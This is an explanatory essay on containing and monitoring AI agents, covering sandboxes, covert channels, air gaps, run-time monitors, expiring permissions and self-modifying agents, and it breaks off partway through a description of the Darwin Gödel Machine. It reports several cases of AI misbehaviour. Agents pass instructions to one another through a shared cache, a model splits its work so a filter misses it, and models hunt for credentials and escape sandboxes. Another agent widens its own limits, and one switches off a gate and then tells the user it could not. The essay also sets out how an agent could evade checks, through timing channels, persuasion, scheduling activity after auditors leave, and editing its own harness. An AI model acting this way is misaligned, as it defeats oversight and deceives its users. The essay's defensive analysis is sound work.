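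In the Harvard Gazette interview *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens mentions a paper his group published the year before on new software and hardware to make escapes harder. He recalls that some people at the time dismissed the threat as science fiction.

### Is a sandbox enough?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) after a series of incidents that included OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. He describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. One of his points, which Willison quotes, would apply even if every sandbox worked perfectly.

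During training, agents in separate sandboxes could all use the same package cache, a store of software that programs download. They discovered that they could leave instructions for each other there, and the instructions changed what the receiving agents did. Green thinks that people's personal agents, connected through email, Slack or shared documents instead of a cache, would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one machine to the next. OpenAI has evidence that its models will pass on instructions of this kind, though Green knows of no case outside testing.

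A containment check would miss this because the agents were permitted to use the cache, and each write to it was an ordinary event. The writes changed another agent's behaviour, and no rule about a single sandbox's files and connections describes that effect. A stronger sandbox around each agent would still leave the cache in place.

Other commentators on the July incident blame poor engineering. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist, wrote that month that an open model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with the right harness. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome considerably. To let buyers compare products, he recommends a public scheme that scores seven layers,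 including file access, network access and credentials. A layer scores 0 for strength if nothing enforces the limit, 1 if a program can ignore it, 2 if software enforces it but an operator could reconfigure it, 3 if the operating system's kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4, the top score, if the limit is part of the system's structure.

They are probably right about this incident. Green himself notes that OpenAI had left a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel unpatched. A scoring scheme would also help a customer avoid the worst products, even if the person recommending it sells in that market. But the score describes the kind of mechanism that enforces a limit, so a kernel with an undiscovered bug would still get a 3. A shared cache that the customer meant the agents to use would not count as a fault either.

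Someone also has to notice when a limit fails. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. A failure can go unnoticed even with a verified framework. Moon and Varshney expect a mismatch between specification and program to leave an audit trail, but in the credentials example the framework refused the read and then recorded a permitted call to `bash`. An auditor would need the operating system's logs to learn that the keys had been taken.

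### Covert channels and the air gap

Information can still get out even if the shell has no network, the virtual machine has no flaws and no agents share a cache. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its author. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could hide the data in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can read the pattern as a code. Lampson called the second kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody designed for communication.

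A program can signal information by using the processor heavily for one second and then pausing, but an action interface has no entry for this. Moon and Varshney's model leaves out timing, so their theorem does not cover such channels. Timing channels are mainly a danger to secrets, because a program cannot delete a file or make a payment by running slowly. They also require a receiver that can observe the timing.

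Very sensitive systems usually rely on an air gap, in which the machine has no network connection and people carry data to and from it on removable media. Takashita analyses this by counting connections. Let *A* be the set of connections that are always open, *R* the set that open at only one moment in each period, and *T* the number of moments in a period. An inspection at a random moment finds only the connections in *A*, except one time in *T*. To block everything permanently, the defender has to block |*A*| + |*R*| connections.

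For an air gap, *A* is empty. If someone brings in a memory stick on one day in 30, an inspector who visits on a random day has a 29 in 30 chance of finding the machine isolated. That finding would be correct for the day of the visit, but the memory stick would still get through on another day. Takashita gives the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that reached an isolated industrial network on removable media. The defender can instead inspect each item as it crosses. This takes little effort and works if the defender has a complete list of the ways to cross, but researchers have found isolated machines leaking data through sound, heat, light and radio emissions.

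An air gap also depends on the people who carry the media and read what the machine produces.

### Persuasion through a permitted message

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an AI confined to answering questions. Such an AI needs no flaw in its box if it can persuade its keeper to open the box or act on its behalf. This is known as the AI-box argument. Takashita describes an eventual escape as the working conclusion of the literature. Some of the early evidence was informal. In 2002 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI in two text conversations with people who had said they would not let it out, and both let it out. He never published the conversations, and two volunteers who had little to lose are weak evidence.

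Today's agents can act through people by making routine requests, without asking to be released. The test-repairing agent can open a change request, which a colleague then accepts or rejects. A check can require that the request go to the right repository and touch only certain files. When the colleague accepts it, the new code runs with whatever permissions the company gives its own software. Suppose the agent writes that the change only renames a variable, when it also opens a connection to an outside server. The framework delivers one permitted message, and the colleague then uses their own permissions to accept the code that opens the connection.

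The policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) receives the full text of the message as part of the action *a*, so it can ban particular words or limit the length. But it can't distinguish a harmful message from a harmless one, because that depends on whether the message is true, what the reader already believes and what the reader is likely to do next, and none of this is in the state or the event. For example, the same sentence can be an honest summary of one change and a lie about another. The harmful act also happens later, outside the framework, so no step of the proof covers it.

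A developer could have a second model judge each message before it goes out. This may well be worth doing, but the limit would then depend on that model's judgement, which will sometimes be wrong. A formal proof would show only that the second model always runs.

AI systems have also been shown to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Giving to charity is very different from handing over a password, and an engineer who knows that an agent may be hostile should be harder to persuade than a member of the public. But a containment check would have to account for the least careful person the agent can reach. In Anthropic's internal exercise, it took no remarkable persuasion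 to get an employee to run a routine-looking prompt that gave away cloud credentials.

Agents have also started to approach people on their own. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. The report does not establish how well this worked, but it shows agents trying to use people to reach a goal.

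### Why a better model matters to a fixed theorem

Moon and Varshney are right that their theorem does not weaken as models improve. But if one of its assumptions is false, the theorem gives no protection against a person or model that discovers this, and a more capable model is more likely to discover it.

Let *q* be the chance that one attempt finds and uses a route around the check. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When effect exclusivity is true, *q* is zero, and so is this chance, however many attempts the model makes. When it is false and *q* is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is about 63%. If a better model raises *q* to one in a hundred, the chance is above 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model can learn from its failures and because one obstacle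 may block every attempt. Still, replacing a weak agent with a strong one can turn a tolerable gap into one that is almost certain to be exploited, even if nobody changes the code.

How often models try to escape containment matters in practice. CoSAI reports that earlier versions of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, searched for credentials and attempted to get around their sandbox. Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely across its products, while the damage one failure could do keeps growing with the agents' access. Training can make attempts rarer while each attempt becomes more likely to work, and the formula does not predict which change will have the larger effect.

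### The price of a narrower interface

Restricting what an agent can do narrows every gap described so far, but it also makes the agent less useful. In *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, about a popular open-source personal agent, the consultancy Thoughtworks doubts that any sandbox removes this trade-off, because a sandbox is a choice about what one is willing to let an agent access and lose. Thoughtworks restricts OpenClaw on its own managed computers, but doubts that such restrictions can last if these agents prove as productive as their supporters claim.

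Willison warns against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside, and an email inbox has all three. An agent that can read mail but not send it is much safer, but less useful to someone who wants help with replies.

Anthropic argues for accepting more risk. A year earlier, it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. It concludes that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, the benefits lost by not using them become large enough to justify deployment, provided that the products can be made safe. Anthropic sells these products, so one should expect it to reach this conclusion. But the pressure to accept more risk is real, and it applies to exactly the general-purpose tools that do most to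 undermine a precise check.

Nine of the ten kinds of effect in Takashita's count remained possible without the shell, but the count does not measure how much useful work an agent loses without it. His categories are broad, so a tool that starts one particular process falls in the same category as a shell that can start any process. A coding agent that could write files but not run its own programs would keep most of its categories and lose much of its value.

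Restricting messages to people reduces an agent's usefulness even more. If an AI may answer only by choosing one of four fixed options, each answer carries at most two bits of information, which leaves almost no room for persuasion. The AI could still leak a 128-bit key in 64 answers to an accomplice who knew the code. The restriction barely interferes with some jobs, such as sorting insurance claims into four queues. But an agent that explains a legal contract or reviews a colleague's design has to write freely, because its user wants the text itself.

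## Long-running agents: permitted steps that add up, and effects that persist

The proof covers runs of any length, so it still holds for an agent that works for a month. But if the policy checks each step separately, it can permit steps that together cause harm. This is an example of Kumar's specification gap, which Moon and Varshney call a property-completeness gap.

### A running total

Suppose a company lets an agent pay small invoices, with a rule that no payment may exceed $50. A planted instruction gets the agent to make 40 payments of $50 to an attacker every day for 30 days. The attacker receives $60,000 in 1,200 payments, all of which the rule permits.

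The remedy is to add a running total to the state. Let *total*(*s*) be the amount the agent has paid before the current step, and suppose the company sets an overall limit of $2,000. The framework now allows a payment of *x* dollars only if

0 < *x* ≤ 50 and *total*(*s*) + *x* ≤ 2,000

After each payment, the framework sets *total*(*s*′) = *total*(*s*) + *x*. The attacker's first 40 payments bring the total to $2,000. The 41st would bring it to $2,050, so the framework refuses that payment and every later one.

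The theorem already covers this rule. The total starts at zero, a permitted payment cannot take it past the limit, and a refused payment leaves it unchanged, so the total stays within the limit for the whole run. PocketFlow's step limit, which Moon and Varshney verified, is the same kind of cumulative rule, but it counts steps instead of dollars.

Such a rule can fail because of small details. Without the condition that *x* is positive, an agent could record a payment of −$50 to make room for another. If the company resets the total on the first of each month, the agent can pay out $2,000 on the last day of one month and another $2,000 the next day. Applying the limit to any 30-day period prevents this, but the framework then has to store the date of each payment and read the time from a clock that the agent cannot set. The total also has to include every way the agent can spend money, such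 as renting servers.

The worst mistake is to lose track of the total paid so far. The theorem covers one run that starts with a total of zero. If the harness starts a new run every morning, the agent can pay out $2,000 a day, or $60,000 in 30 days, and the new limit never refuses any of the attacker's payments. The check therefore has to keep its total in storage that survives every restart and that the agent cannot write to. Agents that draw on the same money also need to share one total.

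### What a monitor can enforce

Run-time checks can enforce a large class of rules, including cumulative limits. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which rules such checks can and cannot enforce. It studied mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that monitor a program's steps and intervene when the next one would break a rule. These mechanisms can base decisions on what the program has done so far in this run, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

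Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in a single run and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. The payment limit is a safety property because no later step can undo the payment that took the total past $2,000. Basin et al. (2012) give another example, history-based access control, in which a user's past actions determine what they may do next.

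Schneider illustrates the idea with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows everything before the first read and blocks every message after it. This may suit a program that runs for a minute, but an agent that runs for a month will probably read a file in its first few minutes and then be unable to send messages for the rest of the month.

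A rule that something must eventually happen is not a safety property. Suppose an agent may shut down a service for maintenance but must restart it at some point. However long the service has been down, the agent might still restart it later, so the monitor can never declare a violation. With a one-hour deadline, the monitor could detect a violation, but Schneider points out that it cannot stop time from passing, so halting the agent would not prevent one. A monitor can enforce a deadline of 100 steps by halting the agent before step 101, but the service would still be down even though the agent had broken no rule. A monitor that can act on its own, such as by restarting the service, can enforce some rules that a monitor that only restricts the agent cannot.

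Enforcing some safety properties also requires memory that keeps growing, though Schneider expected the rules that matter in real systems to need only a modest amount. Monitors running side by side enforce all their rules, so a company can add a monthly limit without changing its limit on single payments.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules cannot be checked one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named these rules and gave a general theory of them in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary rule, or trace property, is a set of acceptable runs, and a system obeys it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on the others.

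They give response times as an example. "The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property, because anyone can check each run from its own record. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run might be acceptable if the other runs are fast.

Secrecy rules are more important for containment. One such rule, noninterference, requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. Suppose an agent can read a confidential file about a merger and writes a short public notice every day. One morning it writes that the office opens "at nine". This is true and harmless, but if the agent would have written "at 9:00" had the merger been cancelled, the wording reveals one bit about the file. Over 30 days, the agent could reveal 30 bits. A monitor that checks only what the agent wrote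 cannot detect this, because the violation depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different.

A company can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as refusing to let any agent that has read the file publish anything. Schneider notes that all monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. They also block some harmless behaviour, and they block more of it in longer runs, since an agent that works for longer is likely to have read more.

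Researchers have also built monitors for rules that involve more than one run, called hyperproperties. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives algorithms for runs that arrive in parallel or one after another. These monitors need much more storage than ordinary ones, which can usually discard a run after judging it. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor for hyperproperties has to keep earlier runs and recheck the growing collection. If the rule compares every pair, 1,000 runs require 499,500 comparisons.

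Even a complete archive is not always enough for a monitor to detect a violation. A rule may require that for every run involving a secret there is another run, without the secret, that looks the same from outside. If the archive contains no such run, one may still appear later, so the monitor can never report a violation. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) addresses this by having whoever writes the rule supply a generator, a function that constructs the possible matching runs. If the generator covers every run the system could produce without the secret, and none of them matches, the monitor can report a violation immediately.

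A useful generator for a language model seems very hard to write. The havoc oracle can emit any action, so it covers everything the model might do, but it would also nearly always supply a match, and the monitor would report almost nothing.

Clarkson and Schneider also identify a problem with proofs by refinement. They describe a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. Every run of a program that always outputs the secret is also a possible run of this system. The program is therefore a valid refinement of the system, but it reveals the secret.

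The havoc oracle also makes arbitrary choices, whereas a real model's choices follow particular patterns. Moon and Varshney's theorem still holds, because Π applies to the steps of single runs, and such rules remain true under refinement, when arbitrary choices are narrowed to particular ones. But a developer who proved a secrecy rule that compares runs for the oracle could not assume that it held for the model.

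A rule can span several sessions without being a hyperproperty. If the check keeps its state between sessions, it can treat 30 daily sessions as one long run, which makes the monthly payment limit an ordinary safety property. The check still cannot enforce the secrecy rule, because that rule depends on runs that never took place.

### OpenAI's change to whole-trajectory monitoring

A running total helps only with quantities someone thought to count. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a less predictable kind of accumulation in a model the company had trained to work alone for very long periods and was using internally.

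Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around the restriction. In one case, a filter blocked its first attempt, and the model rearranged the work so that no single piece would trigger the filter. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome.

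OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions, after finding that its models got worse at this during long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the agent was doing. The change closest to a containment check was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, or trajectory, for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

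OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no detection rate and graded its own results. The replay also tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had prompted them, so it is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

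A trajectory monitor has to assess where a series of actions is leading, so it will sometimes miss a real problem or interrupt harmless work. This makes it closer to supervision than to containment. OpenAI reports that it deliberately made the first version cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since. It would make sense to combine fixed limits on total spending, deletions and other things software can count with a monitor for combinations of actions that nobody foresaw.

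### Effects that outlast a session

Someone who inspects an agent between sessions may find no running process and no open connection, but the agent can still influence its next session through what it has already done. To explain why such an inspection can mislead, Takashita counts the connections across a divide in two ways. The instantaneous cut is the number of connections that cross the divide at one moment, and the temporal cut is the number of different connections that cross it at any time during a period.

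His smallest example has four nodes, which could be computers, numbered 0 to 3. A defender wants to keep 0 and 1 separate from 2 and 3. One network connects the nodes in a fixed ring, while the other uses different connections on even and odd steps.

| | Fixed ring | Alternating network, even steps | Alternating network, odd steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open connections | 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–0 | 0–1, 2–3 | 0–2, 1–3 |
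| Connections across the divide | 1–2, 3–0 | None | 0–2, 1–3 |
| Instantaneous cut | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The temporal cut is 2 in both networks. A defender who inspects the alternating network at an even step sees nothing to block, but a message can travel from node 0 to node 1 at that step and from node 1 to node 3 at the next. In a version with 16,384 nodes, the two halves are unconnected 93% of the time, but the defender would have to block 8,192 connections to keep them permanently separated.

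For a long-running agent, the divide lies between one session and the next. Takashita returned to the inventory of his coding agent's tools and asked which of its ten kinds of effect would survive a context reset, in which the harness discards the agent's working context and builds a new one. Six would survive:

- changes to the code repository
- changes to an external service
- published material
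- messages to people
- actions scheduled for later
- other agents that the agent has started

Of the agent's 143 tools, 66 can produce at least one of these effects. Removing the six tools that Takashita counts as network tools closes none of the six routes, because he classifies reaching the network as a separate kind of effect that leaves nothing behind. A developer therefore cannot make an agent forget by removing the tools labelled "network". Disconnecting the machine from the network would disable many of the tools that publish material or send messages, because they normally need a connection.

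This count is as tentative as the rest of the inventory, and Takashita did not observe a reset. He also assumes that files in the sandbox disappear when the session ends. This is true of the containers in claude.ai, but Claude Code works in a folder on the user's machine, where the files remain. The count for Claude Code would presumably be seven.

Scheduling is unusual because it restarts the agent itself. The agent can arrange to wake later with a message it wrote to itself, so it has some control over when it is active. Suppose it does something harmful on one day in every 30, and auditors watch for six consecutive days, starting at random. They have a 20% chance of seeing it. If the agent can wait until the auditors have finished, the chance falls to zero. The framework's log of scheduled actions would help the auditors more than watching for longer.

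### Permissions that expire

Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studied coding agents that need a file for one part of a task but keep access to it until the whole task ends. He built a reference monitor, PORTICO, that issues temporary permissions and cancels them when that part is finished.

In his main example, an agent has to add a timeout option to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. A written contract specifies what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and what it may never use.

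1. The agent starts with access to the API file and its test.
2. It asks to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It asks for the serialization file, which the contract makes available on request. PORTICO issues handles, which are tokens that each work only for a particular file and type of access, and only while the grant is live.
4. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
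5. PORTICO cancels the handles. If the agent tries to use one again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

PORTICO relies on events from sources it trusts, such as a test the monitor itself ran or a decision by an authenticated person. So the agent cannot extend a grant by claiming it still needs the file, or get a new one by announcing a new phase of work.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both did equally well on the tasks. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. The design almost guarantees this result, since a monitor that cancels a permission ought to reject it afterwards. The equal task performance is more informative because it suggests that cancelling permissions need not interfere with useful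 work.

However, the tasks were short, with four to six steps allowed in the main runs and about ten in the longest tests. An agent that works for weeks would need many more grants, and someone would have to write a contract for stages of the work that are hard to predict. Santos-Grueiro found that a contract that grants too little blocks legitimate work, while PORTICO enforces a mistaken grant just as it enforces a correct one. The event that should end a grant may also come late. If the tests keep failing, the agent could keep its access until that phase of the task ends, so a long-running agent would probably need a time limit as well.

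PORTICO might also approve an action just before a grant expires, and the action might take effect just after. The experiments avoided this by handling requests one at a time. A system that handles several at once would have to check the grant again immediately before each effect.

After an agent's access to a file expires in PORTICO, the contents may still be in the agent's context or in its notes. Those notes might also mention a permission that no longer exists. PORTICO ignores such claims and checks its own records, but an agent that relies on its notes may plan work it can no longer do. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a later paper, is about what an agent needs to remember when others can revoke its permissions.

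### Control over scheduling and stored memory

Cumulative limits and expiring permissions do not block the routes by which an agent's effects carry over from one session to the next. Blocking all six routes that Takashita identifies would make every session start afresh, but he points out that the agent also does its useful work through them. For example, a coding agent that is not allowed to change the repository can only give advice.

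Scheduling is fairly easy to restrict, because a request to wake up later is an action with arguments. A check can limit how many requests are pending and how far ahead the agent may set them. It can also give the new session only basic permissions, whatever the agent held when it made the request. Otherwise, an agent could keep a temporary permission past its expiry by scheduling a session for next week.

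Stored memory is harder to control, partly because it has two uses. The check needs its own records of payments, live grants and expiry dates, and the agent must not be able to change them. Schneider requires the same of any monitor's state. The agent also needs notes it can write freely, or it will have to rediscover everything in each session. A check can limit the size of these notes, delete them after a fixed period and record which session wrote each one.

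These limits apply whether or not the agent's notes are true. Suppose that on Monday the agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction and saves a note that a certain supplier's invoices need no further approval. On Friday, a new session reads the note and starts paying the invoices. The framework permitted the agent to write and read the note, and each payment is under $50. The framework could discard every note the agent wrote after reading an untrusted page, but a web research agent would then lose most of what it had learned. If the company keeps the notes, the $2,000 limit still caps how much the agent can pay because of a false one.

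## Agents that rewrite their own settings and code

In the PocketFlow proof, the list of allowed tools is a constant, so the agent can't change it during a run. If a developer gives the test-repairing agent one more action, `add_tool`, which adds a name to the list, the list becomes part of the state. The rule "every tool call is on the list" then refers to the list as it stands at the time of the call.

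The rule is still provable. At the start the agent has called no tools, so the rule holds. An `add_tool` step makes the list longer, so every earlier call is still on it. A tool call goes ahead only if its tool is on the list, so each new call is on it too. By induction, the rule holds for the whole run, whatever the havoc oracle emits. But the oracle may emit this sequence:

| Action | Result | List afterwards | Does the rule hold? |
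|---|---|---|---|
| Call `bash` | Refused | `run_tests` | Yes |
| Add `bash` to the list | Allowed | `run_tests`, `bash` | Yes |
| Call `bash` to print the user's cloud credentials | Allowed | `run_tests`, `bash` | Yes |

The rule no longer protects anything, because the agent can add any tool before calling it, yet the verifier would still accept the agent. If the developer let the agent remove tools instead, the proof would fail even though the agent would be tightening its own limits, because the record might then contain a call to a tool that is no longer listed.

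The check that Moon and Varshney recommend against silent abstention would not catch this, because the rule does apply to real tool calls. A reviewer could easily miss it too. The list is among the constants, `c`, in Moon and Varshney's main theorem, but among the variables, `v`, in a specification that a language model drafted for the retrieval agent. That is harmless if no step changes the list, but a reviewer has to read every step to find out.

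A developer can repair the rule by checking each call against a second list that doesn't change, so the agent can add tools only within fixed limits. This works for one setting, but an agent that edits its whole harness can also rewrite its memory, its tools and the loop that Dafny checked.

### Moving the boundary outward

The guarantee can still hold when an agent edits its own harness if the developer redefines the oracle. In Moon and Varshney's proof, the oracle stands for the model alone. It can instead stand for the model and every part of the harness that the agent can edit. The framework is then only the part that the agent cannot edit.

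Ren and colleagues represent an agent at time *t* as a pair (*θ*, *Σ*ₜ) of model weights and harness. We can split the harness into an editable part *G*ₜ and a fixed part *K*. The model and *G*ₜ together emit actions, and *K* determines which ones take effect. The theorem covers every possible sequence of actions, so it covers any sequence an agent emits while rewriting *G* between actions. Some agents already work this way. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent as the first software agent to change its own harness, mainly its tools, while working on a task.

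Moon and Varshney already leave the prompts outside the trusted base. Extending this to memory, tool code and control logic is a deduction from their theorem, and it holds only under two conditions.

The first is that no permitted action can change *K* or the limits *K* enforces, even indirectly. For example, if *K* reads its limits from a file when it starts, an agent that can write to that file can change the limits without changing any code.

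The second condition is effect exclusivity, which must now cover code as well as model outputs. If the editable code runs in the same Python process as *K*, it can open a file without going through *K*, and it may also be able to replace *K*'s functions in memory. Gödel Agent, a research system that modifies itself, relies on replacing functions in memory, a technique called monkey patching. *K* therefore has to run somewhere the editable code can reach only by sending requests, such as in a separate process, in the operating system or on another machine.

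The drawback is that *K* now receives coarser events, like any check placed beneath a shell. Once the agent can rewrite a tool, the tool's name and arguments no longer reliably show what it does, and *K* receives only the requests that the tool's code makes to the operating system or the network.

| Original rule | What *K* sees after the move | Can *K* still enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read only files in the workspace | A program opening a file | Yes |
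| Take at most 20 steps | A request to the model | Yes, if the agent can reach the model only through a gateway that counts requests |
| Call only `run_tests` | A program starting | Partly: *K* can limit which programs start, but not what the test code does |
| Refund less than 500 | An encrypted connection to the payment service | No, unless a separate gateway holds the credentials and reads the amount |

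More generally, let *h*(*e*) be the outer event that *K* observes when the original event *e* happens. If *h*(*e*₁) = *h*(*e*₂), as with two encrypted refunds of different sizes, no rule in *K* can allow *e*₁ and refuse *e*₂. Narrow gateways in the fixed part restore some precision, but each gateway is a part the agent can no longer improve.

### A check on one agent's settings file

Most agents that edit themselves today change much less than their whole harness. In *What May an Agent Change About Itself?*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied a deployed agent runtime in which one file describes the agent's tools, schedules, message channels and limits. Every agent gets a `config_set` tool that changes one setting in this file and saves it without asking the user to confirm. The change takes effect the next time the agent starts.

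A real incident prompted the study. A user asked an agent to create a file in a folder it had no permission to write to. The agent added the user's whole home directory to its list of writable folders, then created the file.

Hossain and Mahmud divide the settings into three classes. Ability settings (they call them capability fields) determine what the agent can do, such as which tools are switched on. Scope settings determine where the agent may act and who can reach it. Gate settings control the mechanism that enforces the other limits. The agent may change ability settings when someone asks, but it may never change the other two. In this runtime, the rule protects six settings:

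| Setting | What it controls | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `writeRoots` | Folders where the agent's file tools may write | Scope |
| `allowFrom` | Who may send the agent messages | Scope |
| `server.host` | The network address where the agent accepts requests from other programs | Scope |
| `server.tokenEnv` | Where the agent finds the token that those programs must present | Scope |
| `policy.deny` | Commands that the agent may not run | Gate |
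| `untrusted.onMutate` | Whether the agent may make changes after reading untrusted content | Gate |

The rule runs inside `config_set`, just before the tool saves a change. It blocks every change to the first five settings, even one that would narrow them, because the tool can't always determine whether a new address or list is wider than the old one. For the sixth, it blocks only the value that switches the gate off. It also checks inside longer values, since an agent could hide a new `allowFrom` list in a block of channel settings.

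The tool refuses the owner's requests too if they arrive in conversation, because it receives only text and cannot distinguish an owner from a stranger. If the agent could edit `allowFrom` during a conversation, a stranger's message might persuade it to add that stranger to the list. Owners who want wider limits have to edit the file themselves.

#### What happened without the rule

The experiment used 18 ordinary requests, all of which gave the agent permission to change its settings. Six described a goal, such as calling the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, that the agent could reach most easily by changing a protected setting. Six asked directly for the protected change. The other six asked for legitimate changes, to test whether the rule interfered with them. The main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, received each request six times in most conditions. A small open model, llama3.2:3b,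 received each request once.

With no protection, the OpenAI model saved a protected value on 25 of 72 requests, and the small model did so on 7 of 12. On the wifi request, the OpenAI model opened the agent to the local network in five of six attempts, although the user never mentioned that setting.

In 24 trials of the request for a file in the home directory, the model never widened its writable folders, so the original incident did not recur. Hossain and Mahmud interpret the writes they did see as compliance, because the model had permission to change settings and took the shortest route to what the user wanted. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can remove a limit while trying to help the user, but not that models seek wider permissions for their own purposes.

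They then tried forbidding the changes in the agent's instructions. One version named the six settings, another described the six effects without naming any settings, and a third did both. These are the OpenAI model's saved writes:

| Protection | Requests that described a goal | Requests that asked for the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Instructions naming the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
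| Instructions describing the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both sets of instructions | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Rule inside `config_set` | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prohibition worked only on requests that used the same terms. A model told not to change `server.tokenEnv` refused when the user named that setting, but changed it in all six attempts when the user asked it to use the variable that a password manager exports. Combining the two prohibitions reduced the failures to four. In one of these, the model switched off the gate on changes and then told the user that it could not do so.

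Six wordings of each type are too few to give precise rates, and repeated tries of one wording are not independent. But the pattern appeared in both runs of each single-vocabulary prompt, and the differences on the requests that each prompt stopped are large. The pattern is also expected when a safeguard depends on how a model interprets a sentence. The rule inside `config_set` checks only the value the agent is about to save, so it does not have to interpret the request.

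#### Why attempts matter

Hossain and Mahmud tested the rule with neutral tool descriptions and with the product's real ones. Across both versions and both models, the agent attempted a protected write in 65 of 167 cases and saved none.

The zero is expected, since the code refuses such writes, and it would be almost worthless as evidence without the 65. In an older safety test of the same runtime, the agent read six hostile web pages. Three runs on two models produced no harmful actions, but the models never attempted any, so the gate had nothing to block and a broken gate would have scored the same.

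The number of attempts also suggests that the agent might still save the same values if it found another way to do so. With neutral descriptions, the OpenAI model attempted a protected write on 26 of 72 requests, about as often as with no protection, so the rule stopped the writes without making the model less likely to attempt them. A later pilot found much the same with two newer Anthropic models. Under the rule, Claude Haiku 5.5 attempted 7 protected writes in 12 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 8, and neither saved any.

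The rule did not noticeably interfere with legitimate changes. The OpenAI model completed 22 of 35 such changes with the rule and 21 of 36 without it. Many of the failures were unrelated to protection, since the model often switched on a web tool without specifying a provider.

#### Why a shell voids the result

The list of tools is an ability setting, so the agent may add to it, which is the growing allowlist discussed earlier. Hossain and Mahmud can allow this because they rely on the other limits, such as the writable folders, to contain whatever tools the agent adds. That works for tools that obey those limits, but a shell doesn't obey them and can rewrite the settings file without calling `config_set`.

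An agent could therefore switch on the shell, which the rule permits, wait for the next start, and then change any of the six settings. Hossain and Mahmud state that an ability that lets an agent change its limits indirectly should count as a scope setting, but the product does not yet treat the shell as one.

They also searched for other routes, first by trying 17 suspicious writes by hand, with tricks such as capital letters and nested values. The tool refused nine and saved eight. None of the eight directly widened a limit, though enabling the shell opens the route just described. They then gave the OpenAI model reworded requests, nested values and a user who would not accept a refusal. The model saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases with no protection, and in 0 of 98 with the rule. But when the user asked it to stop refusing commands, it opened the shell route in all five valid tries.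 The agent had only its two settings tools, so it could not then use the shell.

Hossain and Mahmud suggest, but have not built, a second check of the settings when the runtime loads the file. This would catch a file that a shell had rewritten. But a shell running under the same user account might also be able to rewrite the runtime, including the new check. The file and the code that reads it must both be stored where the agent's account cannot write, which is the first condition for moving the boundary outward.

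### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Research systems that rewrite their own code usually start with access to a shell, so a rule inside one tool would not contain them. An influential early example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses scores on coding tests instead.

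Their system began with one coding agent, which had a shell and a file editor, and repeated four steps.

1. It picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studied its own test logs, proposed a new feature and edited its own code to add it.
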